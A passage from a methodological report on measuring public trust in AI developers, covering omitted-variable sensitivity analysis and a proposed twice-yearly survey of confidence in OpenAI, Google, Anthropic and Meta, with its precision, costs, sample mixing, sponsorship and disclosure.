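An analyst who has the individual answers can do more than calculate an E-value. Wainstein and Hazlett (2026), in *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables*, start from a weighted regression of the outcome on the supposed cause and the recorded traits. For Anthropic's survey, this could be a regression of worry on AI use, age, education and occupation. The bias from an omitted variable *Z* is

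$$\text{bias} = \frac{R_{Y\sim Z}\,R_{D\sim Z}}{\sqrt{1-R^2_{D\sim Z}}} \times \frac{\text{SD}(Y^{\perp})}{\text{SD}(D^{\perp})}$$

*D* is the cause and *Y* is the outcome. $R^2_{D\sim Z}$ is the share of the variation in *D* that *Z* explains after accounting for the recorded traits, and $R^2_{Y\sim Z}$ is the same share for *Y* after accounting for both the recorded traits and *D*. The standard deviations measure the variation in *Y* and *D* that the regression leaves unexplained.

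This method's robustness value is the share of the remaining variation in both the cause and the outcome that an omitted variable would have to explain to reduce the effect to zero. With the group sizes assumed earlier and no recorded traits, AI use explains about 1.9% of the variation in worry, and the robustness value is 13%. The hypothetical gap between early adopters and others would explain 16% of the variation in AI use and 10% of the remaining variation in worry. That is just enough to remove the effect, so both methods lead to the same judgment, as they should.

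The main advantage over an E-value is that the analyst can compare the omitted variable with recorded ones, as in Hartman and Huang's method for percentages. Wainstein and Hazlett use a survey of 807 refugees from Darfur, Sudan, to estimate how direct exposure to violence affected attitudes to peace. With one set of weights, they estimated that exposure increased support for peace by 0.089. An omitted variable as strong as gender, which was an important influence on both exposure and attitudes, would reduce the estimate to 0.069, with a confidence interval from 0.015 to 0.117. Anthropic could make the same comparison with age or education. This would answer much of the criticism of E-values, because readers would no longer have to guess what counts as a strong confounder.

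Unlike Hartman and Huang, Wainstein and Hazlett keep the weights fixed and ask how the regression would change. The formula works with any non-negative weights, so an analyst could use it with survey weights, but it would still test only confounding.

The table matches typical claims about trust and AI to the checks they need.

| Claim | Suitable check | Result in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Most US adults lack confidence in AI companies | Tipping gap, or Hartman and Huang's robustness value; an E-value is irrelevant | The majority disappears if non-respondents differ by about 9 points |
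| Using AI at work makes people less afraid of job loss | E-value, or Wainstein and Hazlett's method if the individual answers are available | E-value of 1.92; robustness value of 13% |
| The link between AI use and fear doesn't come from who took the survey | Smith and VanderWeele's bound | Four links of 1.54 could explain it |
| Reading a safety commitment raises trust | Random assignment, then a comparison of weighted and unweighted effects | Trust rises by 0.6 points (invented) |
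| The commitment raises trust by making the company seem more honest | Imai and colleagues' rho analysis | The mediated effect reaches zero at a rho of 0.5 (invented) |
| People who remember reading the commitment trust the company more because they read it | E-value for confounding, plus Imai and Yamamoto's bounds for false memories | False memories in 20% of trusting people would remove the difference (invented) |

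## A survey design for trust in named developers

Pew's question about "U.S. companies" reveals little about any particular developer, and polls about named developers reach many people who have barely heard of them. A repeatable survey could deal with both problems by interviewing about 5,000 US adults from a probability panel twice a year and asking about OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Six questions would be enough:

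1. How much confidence the person has in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, with Pew's wording and answers unchanged.
2. Which companies the person has heard of, from a list of the four developers and a made-up one.
3. How much confidence the person has in each developer they ticked, with the same wording and answers as question 1.
4. Whether the person has heard of a particular safety claim by one of the developers.
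5. How likely that claim is to be correct, after a two-sentence description.
6. How often the person uses AI chatbots.

The general question comes first so that the company names can't influence the answers. Its result can also be checked against Pew's. If the two are far apart, the panel or the surrounding questions probably differ in some way that would affect the company ratings too.

The survey covers only four companies, partly to limit its price. Firms that sell single questions on shared surveys usually charge for rating up to four items on one scale as a single question, so a fifth company would double the price of question 3. The obvious fifth is xAI, but only 15% of voters recognised it in March 2026. At that rate, about 770 people in a sample the size of Pew's could rate it, with a margin of error of 4.1 points.

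### Awareness and "don't know"

People who don't tick a company skip its rating, but they still count in the percentages for all adults. Suppose half of adults know Anthropic, and 40% of those lack confidence in it, 30% have confidence and 30% aren't sure. Then 20% of all adults lack confidence, 15% have confidence and 65% have no opinion.

The pollster should publish figures for all adults and for people who know the company, because either can mislead alone. If awareness rose from 50% to 60% and the newcomers had the same mix of opinions as everyone who already knew the company, the share of all adults who lack confidence would rise from 20% to 24% without anyone in the earlier group changing their mind. The share among people who know the company would stay at 40%. But that share can also rise without anyone changing their mind, if the newcomers are more distrustful than the earlier group.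 Comparisons between two developers should use only people who know both.

### Rotating the claims

Each respondent rates every developer they know, in random order. For a company that half of adults know, asking each person about only two of the four developers would raise the margin of error from 2.2 to 3.1 points. It would not lower the survey's cost, because a four-item scale costs the same as a two-item scale.

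Each safety claim needs its own description and two questions, so each respondent should get only one claim, chosen at random. That leaves about 1,280 people per claim and a margin of error of 3.1 points. Giving everyone all four claims would halve the margin but add six questions, and people would judge the later claims with the earlier ones in mind.

Someone independent of the developers should choose the claims. They could use the risk summaries that SB 53 requires and take each developer's latest conclusion on the same subject, such as whether its newest model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the subjects differed, a developer could look less believable only because its claim was about something more frightening. If a developer has published nothing on the subject, leaving a gap in the results is better than substituting another claim.

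Questions 1 to 3 should never change, but the claims will go out of date. When a claim does, the pollster can show the old claim to half of its group and the new one to the other half. With about 640 people in each half, the margin of error for the difference is 6.3 points, so this comparison would detect only a large break in the series.

### How many people to interview

Gottfried and colleagues had 5,119 respondents, and the design effect was about 1.36. If half of them know a company and 59% of those lack confidence in it, the margin of error is

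$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\times\text{deff}}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.59\times0.41\times1.36}{2{,}560}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

For OpenAI, which about three-quarters of voters recognise, it would be 1.8 points.

Halving the 2.2-point margin of sampling error would take about 20,000 respondents and would barely improve the estimate's accuracy. Probability panels had an average error of 2.6 points in Pew's test. If the bias is that large, Dominitz and Manski's total margin of error falls only from 2.8 points with 5,119 respondents to 2.7 with 20,000.

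Sample size matters more for changes over time, since a constant bias cancels out. The smallest change that two separate samples of *n* people would detect 80% of the time is

$$\Delta = (1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)\times\text{deff}}{n}}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change at 80%. With 5,119 people in each wave, the smallest change the survey has that chance of detecting is 3.2 points for a question that everyone answers and 4.5 points for a question about a company that half of them know. Smaller changes will sometimes be statistically significant, but the survey would often miss them.

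Interviewing the same people again makes the comparison more sensitive, because much of the luck of the draw is then the same in both waves. If a share *k* of each wave also took part in the other, and *r* is the correlation between a person's two answers, the formula becomes

$$\Delta = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)\times\text{deff}}{n}\,(1-kr)}$$

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a correlation of 0.64 when it asked the same people twice about AI's impact on the country. Combining answers into two groups usually lowers the correlation, so these figures assume 0.5:

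| Share interviewed in both waves | Detectable change, all adults | Detectable change, people who know the company (half) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Half | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| All | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Re-interviewing everyone would bias the awareness question, because people learn the companies' names in the first interview. A reasonable compromise is to re-interview half and recruit new respondents for the rest. The new respondents provide a measure of awareness unaffected by an earlier interview, and comparing them with the returning half shows whether that interview affected people's answers.

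NORC sells surveys that interview the same people repeatedly over months or years, with samples of 1,000 to 5,000, but they cover registered voters rather than all adults.

### What it costs

A stand-alone survey gives the pollster the most control. RAND, an American research organisation with a panel of 13,000 adults, charges $32,000 for a five-minute survey of 2,000 of them. Above 1,000 respondents, each additional person adds $12.50 to the price. At that rate, surveying 5,119 people would cost about $71,000, although RAND's price list stops at 2,000.

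On a shared survey, several clients buy questions and split the cost. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel® Omnibus* (2024) lists a monthly survey of 5,000 adults at $4,000 for each of the first three questions and $3,000 for each additional one. Six questions and the individual answers would cost $21,500. Those are 2024 prices, but Ipsos still offers the survey on its *KnowledgePanel* page.

Ipsos invited 7,730 panelists when The Pew Charitable Trusts used this survey in October 2025, and 69% responded. The design effect was only 1.07, but a trust survey should also weight on party and past vote where Ipsos has recorded them, so 1.36 is a safer planning figure.

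Smaller shared surveys are cheaper still. NORC interviews 1,000 adults every two weeks and charges $1,000 for each of the first five questions and $850 for the sixth, so six questions would cost $5,850. SSRS's *National Omnibus Survey* also charges $1,000 per question for 1,000 adults, with discounts after the fourth question. RAND's shared survey runs in April and October, which would suit a survey repeated twice a year. Asking 2,000 adults six questions there would cost $12,000.

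A pollster could also add opt-in respondents to a small probability sample. YouGov charges a $1,900 set-up fee and $900 per question to survey 2,000 adults in its *US Public Affairs Omnibus*. It counts a scale with four companies as two questions, so the total would be $8,200.

| Option | Respondents | Price per wave | Margin, people who know the company (half) | Detectable change, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
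| Stand-alone probability survey, at RAND's rates | 5,119 | About $71,000 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Ipsos shared survey | 5,000 | $21,500 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| NORC shared survey | 1,000 | $5,850 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| NORC shared survey plus YouGov opt-in sample | 1,000 + 2,000 | $14,050 | Depends on the opt-in bias | Depends on whether the bias stays the same |

The NORC figures assume a design effect of 1.81, which NORC reported for one of these surveys. All the shared prices are for simple questions, so a vendor might charge more for descriptions that vary between respondents.

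The large shared survey is the best value because it is about as precise as the stand-alone survey for less than a third of the price. Its main drawback is that other clients' questions may come first, and questions about job losses or cyberattacks could lower trust. The pollster should ask for an early position and find out what precedes the questions in every wave. A small shared survey can show whether most people lack confidence in the industry, but it can't reliably detect a 5-point fall in trust between waves.

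Opt-in respondents are poor value here. Each YouGov respondent would cost $4.10, compared with $4.30 for an Ipsos panelist and $5.85 for a NORC panelist. The combined sample would cost $14,050, enough to pay for two NORC surveys with more than $2,000 left over.

### When opt-in respondents reduce the error

Some researchers have much cheaper sources of opt-in respondents, so it still matters whether combining samples works. The combined estimate is an average of the two samples' results, with a share *w* of the weight on the opt-in result. Its average squared error is

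$$(1-w)^2v_1 + w^2(v_2+b^2)$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances of the probability and opt-in estimates, and *b* is the opt-in sample's bias, assuming the probability sample has none. The error is smallest when

$$w = \frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2+b^2}$$

Suppose 59% of adults lack confidence in AI companies. A pollster has 1,000 probability respondents with a design effect of 1.81, and 2,000 opt-in respondents with a design effect of 1.5. The typical errors, in percentage points, would be:

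| Opt-in bias | Probability sample alone | All 3,000 counted equally | Best possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 5.8 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Simply pooling the two samples reduces the error only if the opt-in sample's bias is below about 2.6 points. At 5.8 points, the average in Pew's test, pooling nearly doubles the error. The best weight for the opt-in sample would then be only 11%, and the 2,000 extra people would barely reduce the error.

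The bias can also vary greatly between age groups in the same sample. Courtney Kennedy of Pew used military service as an example in a 2022 lecture, *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith*. About 4% of adults aged 18 to 34 have served, but the estimate was 7% from the probability panels and 27% from the opt-in samples. Among people aged 55 and over, the true figure was 14%, and the estimate was 17% from both kinds of sample.

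Kennedy concluded that adding opt-in respondents may reduce the error for some groups and increase it for others. A pollster could add only older opt-in respondents, but young adults are the hardest group to keep in probability panels, so the pollster would be adding people in the age groups where they are least needed.

In one of Kennedy's examples, the opt-in samples were more accurate than the probability panels. They put the share of adults with a retirement account at 46%, while the panels put it at 51%, against a benchmark of 33%. But Sen and Lahiri's *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* uses a benchmark of 49.9% for the same surveys. That would make the probability panels more accurate, so the choice of benchmark can decide which sample looks better.

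Sen and Lahiri tested combinations directly on Pew's data. They estimated the opt-in bias for each question and age group from two pairs of surveys, subtracted it from a third opt-in sample, and combined the result with a third probability sample. They then repeated this with smaller parts of that probability sample. Converted to percentage points, the typical errors on 12 yes-or-no benchmarks were:

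| Probability respondents | Probability sample alone | Combined, older method | Combined, Sen and Lahiri's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,912 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 10.4 | 8.6 | 7.9 |

The older method gives a biased opt-in sample less weight but doesn't subtract the bias, and it made the estimates worse when the probability sample had 1,000 respondents. Sen and Lahiri's method improved the estimates at that size but not with the full probability sample of nearly 5,000.

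Sen and Lahiri's method requires an estimate of the opt-in sample's bias from data other than the two samples being combined. If a pollster estimates the bias by comparing those two samples and then subtracts it, the opt-in result becomes identical to the probability result, and combining them changes nothing. Sen and Lahiri had about 20,000 other interviews to draw on. A new survey of trust in developers would have none, so its first wave couldn't use the method.

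As an alternative for that situation, Sen and Lahiri fit a model to the probability sample and use it to predict how each opt-in respondent would have answered. This method performed about as well as the full probability sample alone. But the predictions replace the opt-in respondents' own answers, so there is little reason to pay for those answers.

Other evidence is more favourable to combining probability and opt-in samples. In *The Need for a Recurring Large-Scale Benchmarking Survey*, Enns, Barry and colleagues (2024) found that the best mix for estimating childbirths was about 30% probability respondents and 70% opt-in. An all-probability sample came about 2 points closer than an all-opt-in one to the result of the 2022 House of Representatives vote, but chance could explain the gap. Enns and colleagues think some researchers may decide that such a small gain isn't worth the cost. None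 of the benchmarks measured an attitude like trust. Enns also co-founded the polling company Verasight, which gives him a possible commercial interest in the question.

SSRS reports that *Encipher® Hybrid*, its commercial service for combining samples, has nearly 60% less bias than an opt-in sample alone and a larger effective sample size than a probability sample alone. These comparisons don't show whether its total error is lower than the probability sample's, which a buyer needs to know. If the opt-in bias were 5.8 points, a 60% reduction would leave 2.3 points, already more than the typical error of the 1,000 probability respondents in the example above.

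For this survey, the pollster should use opt-in respondents to test the wording of the claims and leave them out of the published estimates.

### Who pays and who holds the data

Neither an AI developer nor a group campaigning for or against AI regulation should pay for the survey alone. A foundation with no position on the subject would be the simplest sponsor. Several developers and their critics could also pay into a common fund, if a university or independent pollster chose the questions and claims. The contract should let the pollster publish the results whatever they are, and the sponsors should see them at the same time as everyone else.

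If Anthropic sponsored the survey and the invitation said so, people who distrust the company might ignore the survey or answer more harshly. A neutral sponsor would reduce this problem, but respondents would still have an interest in knowing who wants their opinions. The pollster can name the sponsor after the last question and let people withdraw their answers. In the first wave, it could also name the sponsor at the start for a random half of respondents. That experiment could reliably detect an effect of about 4.5 points on the general question.

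The pollster should hold the data and deposit the anonymous answers, weights and questionnaire in a public archive when it publishes the results. Enns and colleagues did this through the Roper Center, an archive of opinion surveys. RAND also lets clients post their data for others to download, for a fee. According to RAND's *Omnibus Surveys FAQ*, clients must pay before they receive any data. This also prevents a sponsor from refusing to pay because it dislikes the results.

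Before the interviews begin, the pollster should publish an analysis plan. It should define lack of confidence as "not too much" or "none", keep "not sure" in the base, and list the weighting variables and the main comparisons. Without a plan, an analyst who can choose among four companies, two bases and several ways to group the answers could almost always find a striking result.

The plan also has to allow for testing four companies at once. If trust in none of them had changed, four independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. Lowering the chance for each test to 1.25% brings this back to about 5%. With separate samples, it also raises the smallest detectable change for a company that half of adults know from 4.5 to 5.4 points.

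### What to publish

AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* require pollsters to explain their methods when they release the results. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists 12 things to report, which now include any use of AI. For this survey, they would be:

| AAPOR item | What the pollster should report |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategy | A survey, repeated twice a year |
| 2. Sponsor and pollster | Both names, and the original source of the money if it isn't the sponsor |
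| 3. Questionnaire | Exact wording and answers, every claim description, and any earlier questions that could have influenced the answers, including other clients' |
| 4. Population | US adults aged 18 and over, with any exclusions |
| 5. Sample | Whether it is a probability, opt-in, AI-generated or combined sample; the supplier, the list it recruited from and whom that list misses; quotas and payments to respondents |
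| 6. Mode | Online or telephone, and the languages offered |
| 7. Dates | First and last day of interviews |
| 8. Size and precision | Number of respondents from each source, and whether the margin of error includes the design effect; no margin for an opt-in sample without a detailed account of the model behind it |
| 9. Weighting | Every step, variable and benchmark, and how the weights combine any separate samples |
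| 10. Data quality | Checks for careless, duplicate and automated answers, and any exclusions or filled-in answers |
| 11. Limitations | A statement that surveys contain errors nobody has measured |
| 12. Use of AI | Each task that AI performed in collecting or processing the data, and how people checked its work |

The results should fit in a table that shows how fragile each figure is. The pollster would fill in one copy for all adults and another for people who know each company:

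| Measure | Estimate | Margin of error | Range under alternative weights | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack confidence in US companies | | | | |
| Lack confidence in OpenAI | | | | |
| Lack confidence in Google | | | | |
| Lack confidence in Anthropic | | | | |
| Lack confidence in Meta | | | | |
| Think OpenAI's claim is likely to be correct | | | | |
| Think Google's claim is likely to be correct | | | | |
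| Think Anthropic's claim is likely to be correct | | | | |
| Think Meta's claim is likely to be correct | | | | |

The alternative weights should include versions with and without party and past vote, and versions that assume different levels of chatbot use. A tipping point depends on the conclusion being tested, so the analysis plan must state in advance a conclusion such as "most adults who know the company lack confidence in it". For a change between waves, the tipping point is the size of the change, because a shift in bias of that size would explain all of it.
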